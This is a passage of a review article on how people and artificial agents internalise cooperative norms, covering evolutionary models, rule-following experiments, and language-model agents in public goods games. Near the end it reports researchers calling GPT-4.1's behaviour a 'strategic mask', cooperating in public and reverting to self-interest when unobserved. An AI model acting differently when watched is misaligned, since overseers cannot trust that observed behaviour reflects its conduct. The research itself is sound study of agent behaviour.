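In Gintis's model, a gene allows its carriers to internalise norms. Carriers learn norms from their parents, and neighbours, schools and rituals win over some of those who did not. The altruistic norm reduces its holder's fitness by a share s. When nearly everyone is altruistic, the wider society converts a share γ of the remaining carriers. A rare selfish carrier has 1/(1 − s) times as many children as an altruist, but only 1 − γ of them stay selfish, so from one generation to the next the selfish type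 changes by a factor of

(1 − γ) / (1 − s)

Altruism is stable if s is below γ. With s at 5% and γ at 30%, selfish carriers decline by 26% per generation. However, this result depends on society teaching the altruistic norm while nobody teaches the selfish alternative.

People may also drop a norm when they see others doing better without it. If α measures the strength of this tendency, altruism is stable only if

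α < (γ − s) / (1 − γ)

With the same numbers, the limit is 0.36, but it falls to 0.07 if the norm reduces fitness by 25%. Gintis accepts that norms that greatly reduce fitness will erode in this way.

The capacity to internalise norms has difficulty spreading while it is rare, because a carrier's partner usually has neither the gene nor the norm, and only one child in four inherits both. It spreads only if the useful norm more than doubles fitness, after subtracting the fitness lost by carrying the gene, or if something else helps, such as carriers tending to mate with one another.

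Nothing in the model so far prevents people from internalising harmful norms, so Gintis added competition between groups. The simulations had 256 groups, each starting with 100 people, about 10% of them altruists. Each group had its own norm, which could help or harm the group. By the end, more than 85% of people held their group's norm, and no group with a harmful norm survived. However, the assumed benefits were generous, since a norm could double everyone's fitness if the whole group followed it, while following it lowered a person's fitness by only 1% to 10%.

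Odouard and colleagues object that people can often see what they would lose by following a norm. Someone who joins a hunt gives up time, and someone who goes to war may die. Odouard and colleagues think it more plausible that people copy others when they know little about the options than that they copy everything.

Gintis answers that it is not obvious which norms benefit the people who follow them, and that people can seriously question only a few of the many beliefs they absorb. Even if evolution made people immune to one norm that left them worse off, culture would produce others. This argument is more convincing for honesty than for war. Telling the truth usually benefits people, so they may not notice when it stops doing so, but few soldiers can overlook the danger of battle. To test the objection, experimenters can tell people exactly what they lose by following a rule and see whether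 they still follow it.

### Conformists in temporary groups

Gintis's altruists benefit from teaching that favours their norm even while it is rare. Conformists give rare behaviour no such help. Lehmann and Feldman (2008), in *The co-evolution of culturally inherited altruistic helping and cultural transmission*, modelled people who learn from their parents whether to help others. Those with a conformist trait then reconsider after joining a group. If a share x of the group helps, a conformist becomes a helper with probability

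x^a / (x^a + (1 − x)^a)

At a = 1, people copy each behaviour in proportion to how common it is. Lehmann and Feldman set a to 5 for strong conformity. At that value, a conformist in a group of five becomes a helper 12% of the time if the group has two helpers and 88% of the time if it has three.

Helpers started at 20% of the population and disappeared, although helping produced a benefit 100 times as large as the helper's loss. In randomly formed groups of five with 20% helpers overall, less than 8% of conformists become helpers after one round of copying, because most groups start with a majority of non-helpers.

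After each generation, the model dissolves all groups and forms new ones at random. About 6% of the groups in this example have a helping majority by chance. If these groups lasted, conformity would bring them close to full helping, and they could outgrow the others. Instead, their members' children are scattered into new groups, where non-helpers are usually the majority. Odouard and colleagues suggest that this reshuffling may explain the negative result.

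Reshuffling alone cannot explain why helping failed, because helping spread in the same reshuffled groups when people copied behaviours in proportion to their frequency. Lehmann and Feldman attribute the failure to conformity's bias against rare behaviours. Conformity and reshuffling together prevent helping from spreading, because conformity needs lasting differences between groups to favour cooperation, and reshuffling removes them. Helping did better when everyone with the learning trait copied one randomly chosen leader. It could then spread in groups of any size, provided that the cost of helping was low relative to its benefits and the learning trait had no cost.

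*Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) defends the older view that culture helps cooperation evolve. It argues that culture often adapts faster than genes, and that fast adaptation creates differences between groups when several outcomes are stable. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether real groups stay different long enough for cooperation to evolve.

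### Following a rule alone

Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, used a rule that is much harder to misunderstand than a public goods game. Online participants moved a circle to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money, worth a dollar in total, and lost one unit per second. The light turned green after 12 seconds. Participants read that they would earn the most by finishing as fast as possible, but that the rule was to wait for green.

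Participants did the task alone and anonymously, breaking the rule harmed nobody, and there was no penalty. Those who waited gave up about 48% of what they could have earned. Even so, most people waited, and other researchers got similar results with the same task and related ones:

| Setting | Followed the rule |
|---|---|
| Online, no questions about earnings | 70% |
| Online, questions about earnings first | 58% |
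| Online, abstract version without a traffic light | 60% |
| Students in a Nottingham laboratory | 60% |
| People aged 10 to 20 in a Berlin laboratory | 53% |
| Swedish online panel, abstract version | 55% |
| Sorting balls into the less profitable bucket, five countries | 56% |

The first two rows bear on the objection to Gintis. When participants first had to answer questions about what they would earn by following or breaking the rule, the share who followed it was 12 percentage points lower, but still a majority. People will therefore knowingly give up money to follow a rule that has no evident purpose. Following the rule cost them only about half a dollar, so the result is limited evidence about norms that demand large sacrifices.

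People who waited may have internalised a fixed norm, or they may have waited only because they thought most others would. To distinguish these explanations, Gächter and colleagues asked 159 other people whether they would follow the rule in each of five cases, from almost nobody else following it to almost everyone. Of these, 20% always followed, 34% never did, 31% followed once enough others did, and 15% showed no consistent pattern. A parallel test, which varied how many people disapproved of breaking the rule, gave similar shares. Across these and later tests, about 23% followed the rule unconditionally.

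These people answered hypothetical questions, so the researchers also showed participants what others had actually done. More than 7,000 people did the task three times, first alone, then usually with one to six other circles on the screen, and then alone again. The circles replayed the moves of earlier participants. In the second round, 77% of those who saw no other circles followed the rule, compared with 55% of those who saw all six others break it. In groups of at least two, a single rule-breaker lowered the rate of rule-following by about eight percentage points, while seeing everyone obey raised it only slightly.

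When all six broke the rule, rule-following fell by 22 points to 55%, so more than a quarter of those who would otherwise have followed the rule broke it. Rule-following should have collapsed if everyone had internalised whatever the people around them did, and should not have changed if everyone had internalised a fixed norm. Some of the 55% may still have been conditional followers, since seeing six strangers break a rule need not change someone's mind about what most people do. In hypothetical cases where almost nobody followed the rule, only about 28% said they would. The share with a fixed norm is therefore probably between a fifth and a half, at least for this rule.

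The third round showed a small lasting effect. For each additional percentage point of rule-breaking that people had seen, they were 0.12 percentage points more likely to break the rule later when alone. Going from seeing nobody break the rule to seeing everybody break it would add about 12 points. Majority internalisation predicts this kind of change, though a single exposure is a weak test of it. Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025), in *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, confirm with a new task that seeing violations leads people to commit more.

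Other motives added little to rule-following unless a penalty was very likely. In a later series, 55% of participants followed the rule with nothing else at stake. The figure rose to 61% when breaking the rule cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross. Adding a 10% risk that rule-breakers would lose all their earnings made almost no difference, but a 90% risk raised compliance to 78%.

The experimenters stated the rule themselves, so participants may have been obeying an authority. Gächter and colleagues accept this, but reply that a rule is by nature a demand. The experiments therefore measure respect for a rule set by someone else, which is closer to fixed-norm internalisation than to a norm that emerges within a group. Participants also did not have to contribute to a public good, although Gächter and colleagues report that rule-followers are also more likely to be conditional cooperators.

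### People with both kinds of norm

Since people respond both to rules and to one another, later models combine the two influences. In the model of Gavrilets (2021), in *Coevolution of actions, personal norms and beliefs about others in social dilemmas*, a person chooses the contribution x that maximises

A₀ × payoff − ½·[A₁(x − y)² + A₂(x − ỹ)² + A₃(x − x̃)² + A₄(x − G)²]

Here y is the amount the person thinks right, ỹ is the amount they believe others think right, x̃ is what they expect others to give, and G is the amount an authority promotes. Each A is the weight of one influence.

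Suppose A₀ is 1, the other weights are 0.1, and in the linear game these four amounts are 20, 12, 8 and 20 tokens. Their average is 15, and the cost of contributing lowers the best choice to 13.5. If the person expects others to give 4 tokens instead of 8, the best choice falls to 12.5. Someone with this mixture of motives partly matches others' contributions and has no threshold.

In the equations of *Modelling social norms*, the personal norm also moves over time towards what the person did, what others did and what the authority promotes. People who give less than they think they should therefore gradually lower their view of how much is right.

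In a simplified case, everyone is alike and the authority influences what people do but not what they believe. Without an authority, a group whose norms and expectations all start at 10 tokens contributes 8. Its norms and expectations then drift down towards 8, and contributions keep falling to zero. If the authority promotes a contribution of 20 tokens with a weight of 0.1, contributions settle at 14, and with half that weight they settle at 8. Gavrilets also finds that, in the full model, long-run behaviour depends mainly on the balance between payoffs and the authority's values, so an internalised norm lasts only as long as the effort to promote it. *Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas* (2024) reports experiments that estimate these influences and recommends adapting interventions to the situation and the individual, so no single set of weights is likely to fit everyone.

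### Comparing the two kinds of internalisation

When cooperation is low, an agent that has internalised a fixed norm strongly enough still contributes, even if it is the only one. It can therefore start a cascade among threshold players, like the agent with a threshold of zero in Granovetter's example. Majority internalisers have to wait until most of their group happens to cooperate. But fixed-norm internalisers have to become common enough first, and the punishment that helps them spread reduces the punisher's payoff most when there are many free riders.

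A fixed-norm internaliser keeps contributing at a loss however many others free ride. A majority internaliser stops contributing once most others have stopped. This protects its own payoff but removes a contribution when the group most needs one. Free riders can still exploit a majority internaliser while they are a minority.

A fixed norm partly protects an agent from following a bad majority. The traffic-light experiments suggest that many people keep to a rule even when everyone they can see breaks it, though Gavrilets's later model implies that their resolve will weaken over time if nobody renews it. An agent that internalises the majority's behaviour as its norm has no such protection. Punishment does not reliably help either kind of agent, because people can also punish those who refuse to follow a harmful norm (*Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*).

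**Dependence on whoever chose the norm.** Fixed-norm internalisers will follow a harmful norm as faithfully as a useful one, and seeing others abandon it will do little to correct them. *Authority matters* notes that norms may serve a society's powerful members rather than everyone. Even a group that chooses its own norms has to decide how much effort to put into instilling them. In *The whip and the Bible* (Dutta, 2021), groups spend resources to turn some members into "acolytes", who behave prosocially by conviction, and rely on incentives for the rest. Majority internalisers don't need anyone to choose their norm, but this also means that no one can guarantee it will be cooperation.

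## How language-model agents respond to each other's contributions

A language model can play a public goods game if a program sends it the rules and earlier results as text and reads a contribution from its reply. Researchers usually form a group from copies of one model and send each copy its own messages. Playing does not change the model, so earlier rounds can affect an agent's contribution only through the text it receives.

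Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced. One used more recent models, but none tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Contributions over time

Like people, many language models start the repeated linear game by contributing about half their tokens, but the models' contributions do not then decline. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, in the four-player game with 20 tokens. In the human data it used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round on average, depending on size, and very few combinations of settings produced a decline.

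Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran the same game with twelve small open models and got complete results for eleven. Eight started by contributing close to half the endowment, but none ended near the human level of 15%. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three contributed exactly the same, and one went from contributing 15% to nothing. In the same software, the contributions of a simple simulated conditional cooperator fell from 48% to 7%, so the set-up did not prevent a decline.

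Contributions fell over time in two experiments, though not for every model. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, put agents in groups of three, where each contributed either 10 units or nothing. Between 40% and 60% of agents contributed at first, and cooperation then declined, more steeply with Vietnamese prompts than with English ones. Agents cooperated more when the multiplier on contributions was higher. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, studied groups of ten, in which GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 gave less over time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give more.

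Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that contributions in a single experiment rose, fell, stayed fixed or oscillated, depending on the model.

| Study | Models | Players and rounds | Multiplier (marginal return) | Instructions | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* | Qwen 2.5, six sizes | 4 players, 10 rounds | 1.6 (0.4) | Neutral, cooperative or competitive | Mostly flat or rising |
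| Bin Tareaf | 12 small open models | 4 players, 10 rounds | 1.6 (0.4) | Neutral, with variations | Mostly flat or rising |
| Huynh and colleagues (2025) | Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, Mistral Large | 3 players, 10 rounds | 1.1, 2.0 or 2.9 (0.37, 0.67 or 0.97) | Names the game; maximise own payoff | Falling |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 | 10 players, 10 rounds | 3 (0.3) | Rules, current wealth and last results | Falling for two of three models |
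| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Four conventional and three reasoning models | 7 players, 15 rounds | 1.6 (0.23 if all share one pool) | Names the game; sets no goal | Four different patterns |

The instructions may explain some of these differences. Huynh and colleagues told every agent to maximise its personal payoff, whereas the neutral prompt for Qwen 2.5 set no goal. But the competitive prompt for Qwen 2.5 also gave agents the goal of maximising their own earnings, and only the larger models made lower first contributions under it.

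### Free riding by reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared three OpenAI reasoning models with four conventional models. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, each with its own pool. Only one group allowed sanctions. After seeing the contributions, its members could spend up to 20 further tokens on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on a punishment took away three.

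| Model | Mean contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or less | Chose the group with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
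| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |

The four conventional models moved towards high contributions over the 15 rounds, while o1-mini's contributions collapsed to zero. At low and medium effort, o3-mini stayed near a fixed amount, often 10 tokens. At high effort, it switched between cooperating and defecting, as did o1-preview.

All the reasoning models contributed less on average than the conventional ones, but not all of them free rode. The models also differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. The only comparison within one model is between o3-mini's effort levels, where the average contribution rose with more reasoning. This evidence is also weak, because the researchers could afford only one run of o3-mini at high effort and one of o1-preview.

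Other work supports a link between reasoning and free riding. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step or reflect in a public goods game, and also compared off-the-shelf models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players* cites them for the finding that reasoning models free ride more. Bin Tareaf found that asking one small model, Qwen3-8B, to reason step by step lowered its cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by 99 percentage points.

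The models also used sanctions differently from people. In the human experiment on which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues based their design, participants punished 1.66 times for every reward. None of the models punished more often than it rewarded, and GPT-4o never punished at all. A reward only moved a token from one group member to another, while a punishment destroyed four of the group's tokens. When Bin Tareaf's agents could punish but not reward, final contributions fell significantly in four of nine models. The two models that never punished contributed the same as before.

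### Flat contributions and contribution schedules

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players* concludes that its agents play at a fixed level and do not revise their beliefs about others during the game. Flat contributions are weak evidence for this, because agents that partly match each other can also produce them. If each agent gives 3.2 tokens plus 0.6 times the others' average, a group that starts at 8 tokens each stays there, and one that starts at 4 rises to 5.6 and then 6.6. Students' contributions in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment declined because their average schedule had a much lower fixed point, near 1.7 tokens.

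The paper provides better evidence because its experiment is the only one of these that measured the schedule directly. The experimenters asked an agent how much it would contribute if each of the other three gave a certain amount, from 0 to 20 in steps of two. The model answered 20 times for each amount. The test covered three model sizes and five temperatures, which control how random the answers are.

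| Model size | Extra tokens given per extra token from others |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.12–0.23 |
| 7 billion | 0.25–0.34 |
| 32 billion | 0.47–0.70 |

The largest model matched others' contributions about as closely as many people do. The middle-sized model's pattern is less certain because its standard errors are more than half the size of its slopes.

As with people, a slope does not show whether a model has a threshold. An agent that gives 5 tokens when the others give less than 10, and 15 tokens otherwise, would have a slope of 0.68 on these eleven amounts, which is within the largest model's range. Averaging could also hide a threshold that varies from one answer to the next. The individual answers could show whether there is one, but the paper fits only straight lines.

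The procedure also differs from the one used with people. A student filling in a contribution table sees all 21 rows together, whereas the model answered each question separately. The prompt also described a ten-round game with fixed partners instead of a single round, so a model might match a high contribution to keep the others contributing.

The same paper tested whether agents take account of how long the game lasts. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. Yet when the prompt announced the final round, the model gave its usual amount at four of the five temperatures. This suggests that it was responding more to the type of game than to the current round. Larger models may behave differently. The paper cites a 2026 benchmark of 25 models by Affonso, in which models defected in the last round.

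Huynh and colleagues (2025) tried to identify agents' rules from their moves, but only in the two-player prisoner's dilemma. They trained a classifier to recognise four strategies: always cooperating, always defecting, tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move) and win-stay, lose-shift (repeating a move after a good result and otherwise switching). GPT-4o's play most often fitted win-stay, lose-shift (34%), followed by always cooperating (26%). Mistral Large's play was spread fairly evenly across the four.

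These shares are weak evidence of which rule a model follows, because when both players cooperate throughout, their play fits three of the four strategies. The researchers counted such play under every strategy it fitted, and left out games that the classifier could not label with at least 90% confidence. The paper's results by language also contradict each other. The main text reports more constant defection in Vietnamese than in most other languages, while the appendix reports the most unconditional cooperation in Vietnamese.

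### Scripted partners

Researchers can test more directly whether agents adjust by controlling what the other players do. Several of the same researchers did this with newer models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026). In its step-level game, six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise everyone loses it all with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

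Each model played with five scripted partners and was not told that they were scripted. The group cannot reach the target if the partners never contribute, and the partners reach it by themselves if they always contribute 4. Contributing is a waste in both cases, but an agent needs time to learn this. The outcome is usually settled after about six rounds, when the pool has either reached the target or can no longer reach it. The table gives average contributions before and after that point.

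| Model | Before: partners give 0 | Before: partners give 4 | After: partners give 0 | After: partners give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Of the five models, only Claude Haiku 4.5 behaved like a conditional cooperator, giving nearly twice as much to generous partners as to selfish ones while the outcome was undecided. The other four gave less to generous partners than to selfish ones. Once the outcome was settled, three of the models almost stopped contributing, while Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 continued even though their contributions could no longer change it. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of these wasted contributions may come from arithmetic errors.

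For every model except Grok 4.20, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, so these agents do not just contribute a fixed amount. But their responses do not show how they would play the linear game, where generous partners do not reduce the need for an agent's own contribution.

A single agent can make a group fail if the group would otherwise only just reach its target. Groups of only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always succeeded because nearly every agent gave exactly 2 units a round. When Qwen3-235B took one of the six places, only 11 of 30 groups succeeded. Qwen3-235B usually contributed for nine rounds and then gave nothing in the last.

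### Memorised games and prompt wording

Language models are trained on text about public goods experiments, which complicates comparing them with people. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) describes a game in which two players decide how much of $100 to put in a pot that grows by 30%. The prompt did not name the game, but one model replied that it was a classic scenario "often called a 'Public Goods Game.'" The prompts in *Corrupted by Reasoning* and in the 2025 experiment by Huynh and colleagues did name the game. A model might therefore contribute half because people in published experiments do, or nothing because textbooks give that as the equilibrium.

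Changing the payoffs can expose such habits. In one version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Bin Tareaf gave cooperation the higher payoff in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds, as if defection still had the higher payoff. However, there was no consistent difference in behaviour between models that could name a game when asked and those that could not.

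Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test by setting the risk of loss to zero, so that contributing helped nobody. Four of the five models still gave about as much as at other risk levels. Adding that only the agent's own final payoff mattered changed this for most of them:

| Model | Units given at zero risk, neutral wording | With the goal stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
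| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

This resembles the experiments in which people give money to computers, and is similarly ambiguous. Without a stated goal, an agent may treat contributing its share as the task. For some of the models, it is less likely that they couldn't work out the payoffs. When asked separately, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which strategy paid more at low and high risk, yet they contributed almost the same amount at both.

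Even prompt changes that carry no information can affect cooperation. When Bin Tareaf presented an agent's character description as a table instead of a sentence, Qwen2.5-7B's contributions rose by 21% of the endowment. Swapping the order of the two options in the prisoner's dilemma lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Most changes of this kind had no significant effect, but a slope measured with a single prompt may still depend as much on that prompt as on the model.

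### Committed minorities in naming games

If agents respond to one another, a few committed ones might change the behaviour of a whole group. This is easiest to test in coordination games, where an agent loses no payoff by joining a new majority. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) reported that groups of language models form shared conventions and have tipping points, as human groups do. Bin Tareaf writes that Barrie and Törnberg objected that such results look the same as those of models reproducing experiments described in their training data.

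Bin Tareaf tested this with 24 agents that met in random pairs and tried to choose the same name from a list of ten. In most models, the agents agreed almost immediately. Every agent had seen the names in the same order, so Bin Tareaf then shuffled the list separately for each agent. Seven of eight models still reached agreement in every run, but took about 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Five of the quickest still converged on the same name as before, which suggests that they shared a preference for that name and did not just pick the first on the list.

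In another set of runs, between 10% and 40% of the agents always used a different name. Two models abandoned the established name when 20% of agents did this, five did so only at 30% or 40%, and two kept it even at 40%. None of the models tipped between 21% and 25%, the range Bin Tareaf takes from the human experiments by Centola and colleagues. As with the human experiments, these tipping points need not apply where cooperating lowers an individual's own payoff.

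### Committed cooperators in a public goods game

Hu and colleagues tested committed minorities in a game where cooperation is costly. Ten agents started with 10 tokens each and chose what share of their wealth to contribute in each of ten rounds. The game tripled the pool and divided it equally among the agents, who kept their wealth from round to round. Zero, one or two of the ten agents were simple programs that always contributed everything.

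The researchers also varied whether agents saw each individual's contribution or only the group average, and whether they knew when the game would end. They ran each combination three times with each of three models, for a total of 108 sessions.

Committed cooperators led the other agents to contribute more. For DeepSeek-V3, the baseline, the estimates imply that contributions fell by 3.1 percentage points a round without committed cooperators, fell by 0.2 points with one, and rose by 1.2 points with two. Making individual contributions public also roughly cancelled the decline. Two committed cooperators had a larger effect than one, unlike in Suri and Watts's experiment with people. But comparing only groups with zero, one and two committed cooperators can't show whether the effect grows gradually or has a tipping point.

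To find out why contributions rose, Hu and colleagues asked agents to predict what the others would give and split each contribution into three parts:

contribution = others' actual average + error in belief + deviation from belief

If the others give 60% on average, and an agent expects 50% and gives 45%, its error in belief is −10 points (50 − 60) and its deviation is −5 points (45 − 50). With two committed cooperators, the error was 5.0 points lower than without any, and the deviation was 4.1 points lower. Hu and colleagues interpret the lower error as pessimism and the lower deviation as free riding on the committed cooperators.

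Much of this follows from arithmetic, because the committed cooperators count towards the others' average, so ordinary agents give less than that average unless they also contribute everything. If all eight ordinary agents gave 59%, each would face an average of 68.1% from the other nine. The two parts would then add up to −9.1 points, which is the sum of the two estimates. The deviation can also fall without agents becoming less willing to cooperate. An agent that gives three quarters of what it expects from others falls 10 points short when it expects 40%, and 15 points short when it expects 60%.

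### Compliance or internalisation

An agent that contributes only because others are watching or may respond is complying with a norm but has not internalised it. To test for internalisation, Hu and colleagues told each agent after the tenth round that it would play a single round with nine strangers. The agent kept a summary of its beliefs but no record of past contributions, and the new game had no committed cooperators.

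In this round, agents from groups with committed cooperators gave no more overall than agents from groups without them. The model mattered much more. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of 10 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash considerably more, and GPT-4.1 very little. Hu and colleagues conclude that the earlier rise in contributions was compliance that depended on the setting.

The effect usually ended with the game, but the reason is unclear because the new round removed the familiar partners, the history, the committed cooperators and the prospect of future rounds all at once. An agent that had internalised a norm of matching what others give might also give less when grouped with nine strangers whose behaviour it had no evidence about. Since the model had not changed, an agent could carry over only what its summary contained, so the test also depends on what the summary left out.

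Comparing public with anonymous play comes closer to testing how agents behave when unobserved. Agents cooperated more in public, as compliance predicts. But public play also gave them more information, since they saw each member's contribution instead of an average. A cleaner test would vary only whether others could see an agent's choice.

Hu and colleagues also looked for signs of internalisation in the agents' written reasoning. Agents used words about cooperation equally often whether there were no committed cooperators or two. They used words about risk less often when there were two, which the researchers take as a sign that agents felt safer, but the drop was only from 0.83 to 0.80 per 100 characters. Word counts are also weak evidence about motives, because an agent's explanation may not reflect what determined its choice.

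The one exception to the lack of a lasting effect was that GPT-4.1 gave about two tokens more to the strangers if it had previously played in public with two committed cooperators. Under those conditions, it had also given more than it expected from others during the main game. Hu and colleagues call this a strategic mask and say that GPT-4.1 went back to self-interest once nobody was watching, but some of its cooperation lasted after this condition. The extra giving to strangers could be a trace of internalisation, or the summary may have led GPT-4.1 to expect more from them. It could also be chance, since there were only six sessions under these conditions.

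## Building threshold rules into artificial agents

A designer can program a threshold rule directly into an agent. Many agents instead learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to repeat those that bring high rewards. The designer then has to choose rewards that lead the agent to learn the threshold rule.

### A bonus for contributing alongside others

The reward is a number that the designer defines, and it need not equal the agent's earnings. In the linear game, the designer could add a bonus of w for each token an agent contributes, but only in rounds when at least k of the others contribute:

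reward = e − g_i + m·Σg_j + w·T·g_i

Here T is 1 if at least k others contribute and 0 if fewer do. Each contributed token changes the agent's reward by m − 1 + w·T. Below the threshold this is a loss of 1 − m, as in the ordinary game. Above it, contributing pays if

w > 1 − m

If each token contributed returns m = 0.4 tokens to every group member, contributing a token earns an agent more than keeping it only if the bonus per token contributed exceeds 0.6. With a bonus of 1, an agent whose three partners each contribute all 20 of their tokens gets a reward of 52 for also contributing 20 and 44 for contributing nothing.

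The bonus therefore adds a second equilibrium: everyone contributing is now stable, as well as nobody contributing. If all agents have the same threshold, no mixture of contributors and free riders is stable. Each free rider sees one more contributor than each contributor does, so if the contributors see enough others to keep contributing, the free riders would gain by joining them.

Agents that choose at the same time have to guess what the others will do. If an agent believes with probability q that at least k others will contribute, contributing pays on average when

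q > (1 − m) / w

With m at 0.4 and a bonus of 1, q must be above 0.6. Doubling the bonus lowers this to 0.3. Being 60% sure that enough others will contribute can require much more confidence in each of them. If each of ten agents expects every other agent to contribute with the same probability, independently, that probability must be above about 65% when the rule requires six of the nine others to contribute, and above 94.5% when it requires all nine.

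*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that adaptive reward schemes of this kind significantly raised cooperation among self-interested learners in public goods games. But the bonus is a training signal, not money, so an agent still earns more money by free riding. A company that runs one agent among its competitors' agents would therefore profit from training its agent without the bonus, unless the others noticed and stopped contributing.

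### Errors and free riders

Agents that intend to contribute sometimes fail to because a message gets lost or a program crashes. Suppose each of an agent's nine partners fails in 5% of rounds, independently of the others. All nine contribute with probability 0.95⁹, or 63%, so an agent that requires all nine doesn't meet its threshold in 37% of rounds. An agent that requires only six doesn't meet its threshold when at least four partners fail in the same round, which happens in less than 0.1% of rounds.

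A lower threshold also lets more partners free ride permanently. The last column of the table shows how often the threshold is missed when as many partners free ride as the rule allows and only the others make occasional errors.

| Partners who must contribute | Missed when all nine try to contribute | Free riders the rule allows | Missed with that many free riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 37% | 0 | 37% |
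| 8 | 7% | 1 | 34% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 2 | 30% |
| 6 | 0.06% | 3 | 26% |

Free riders thus use up the slack meant for mistakes. They also lower everyone else's earnings. With m at 0.4 and three free riders in the group of ten, the seven contributors earn 56 tokens each instead of 80, while the free riders earn 76.

Errors do more damage if agents react to the previous round. Under the unanimity rule, a single failure ends cooperation for good. Since at least one of the ten agents fails in 40% of rounds, cooperation would last about two and a half rounds on average. Under the six-of-nine rule, cooperation ends only if at least four agents fail in the same round, which happens about once in 1,000 rounds.

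These figures assume that errors are independent. Ten copies of one model may all misread the same message, and then a low threshold offers little protection. If errors are independent and the designer controls the whole group, errors are a bigger threat than free riders, and a low threshold makes sense. In an open system where anyone can add an agent, the designer has more reason to set a high threshold, or to exclude free riders individually.

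### Judging partners by results

An agent that cannot see what others contribute can still check how much it earns. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, built an agent for two-player games that cooperates while its average reward is above

T = (1 − α)·ρ_CC + α·ρ_CD

and otherwise defects. Here ρ_CC is what the agent earns when both players cooperate, ρ_CD is what it earns when it cooperates with a defector, and α sets how lenient it is. A higher α causes fewer false alarms but misses more defectors.

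One test of the rule was a fishing game in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point and mature fish are worth 3. Fish mature as they swim across, so a cooperative agent leaves the young ones for its partner. The threshold agents kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly protected themselves against defectors.

An agent that judges its partner by results can be slow to detect a defector when losses are rare but large. In a version of the video game Pong, scoring a point earned a player 1 and cost the partner 2/p with probability p. With p at 0.1, the partner loses 20 points one time in ten, so ten selfish points in a row have a 35% chance of causing no loss. Defectors exploited the threshold agent in short games of this kind. An agent that judged each action by its expected consequences avoided the problem but needed much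 more computation.

A running average also reacts slowly to a change in a partner's behaviour. In the four-player linear game, where ρ_CC is 32 tokens and ρ_CD is 24 with one free rider, an α of 0.25 gives a threshold of 30. If one partner starts to free ride after 100 rounds of full cooperation, the average stays above 30 for another 33 rounds.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, use a rule that avoids this delay. Their agent keeps a score that rises when its partner's action is worth less to the agent than cooperation would have been. When the score passes a limit, the agent defects for a set number of steps, resets the score to zero and cooperates again. The score never falls below zero, so a partner cannot build up credit by cooperating. If a free rider costs the agent 8 tokens a round and the limit is 20, the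 agent defects after three rounds, however long the partner cooperated before. The automatic return to cooperation also stops one mistake from ending cooperation for good.

### Reciprocity in learning agents

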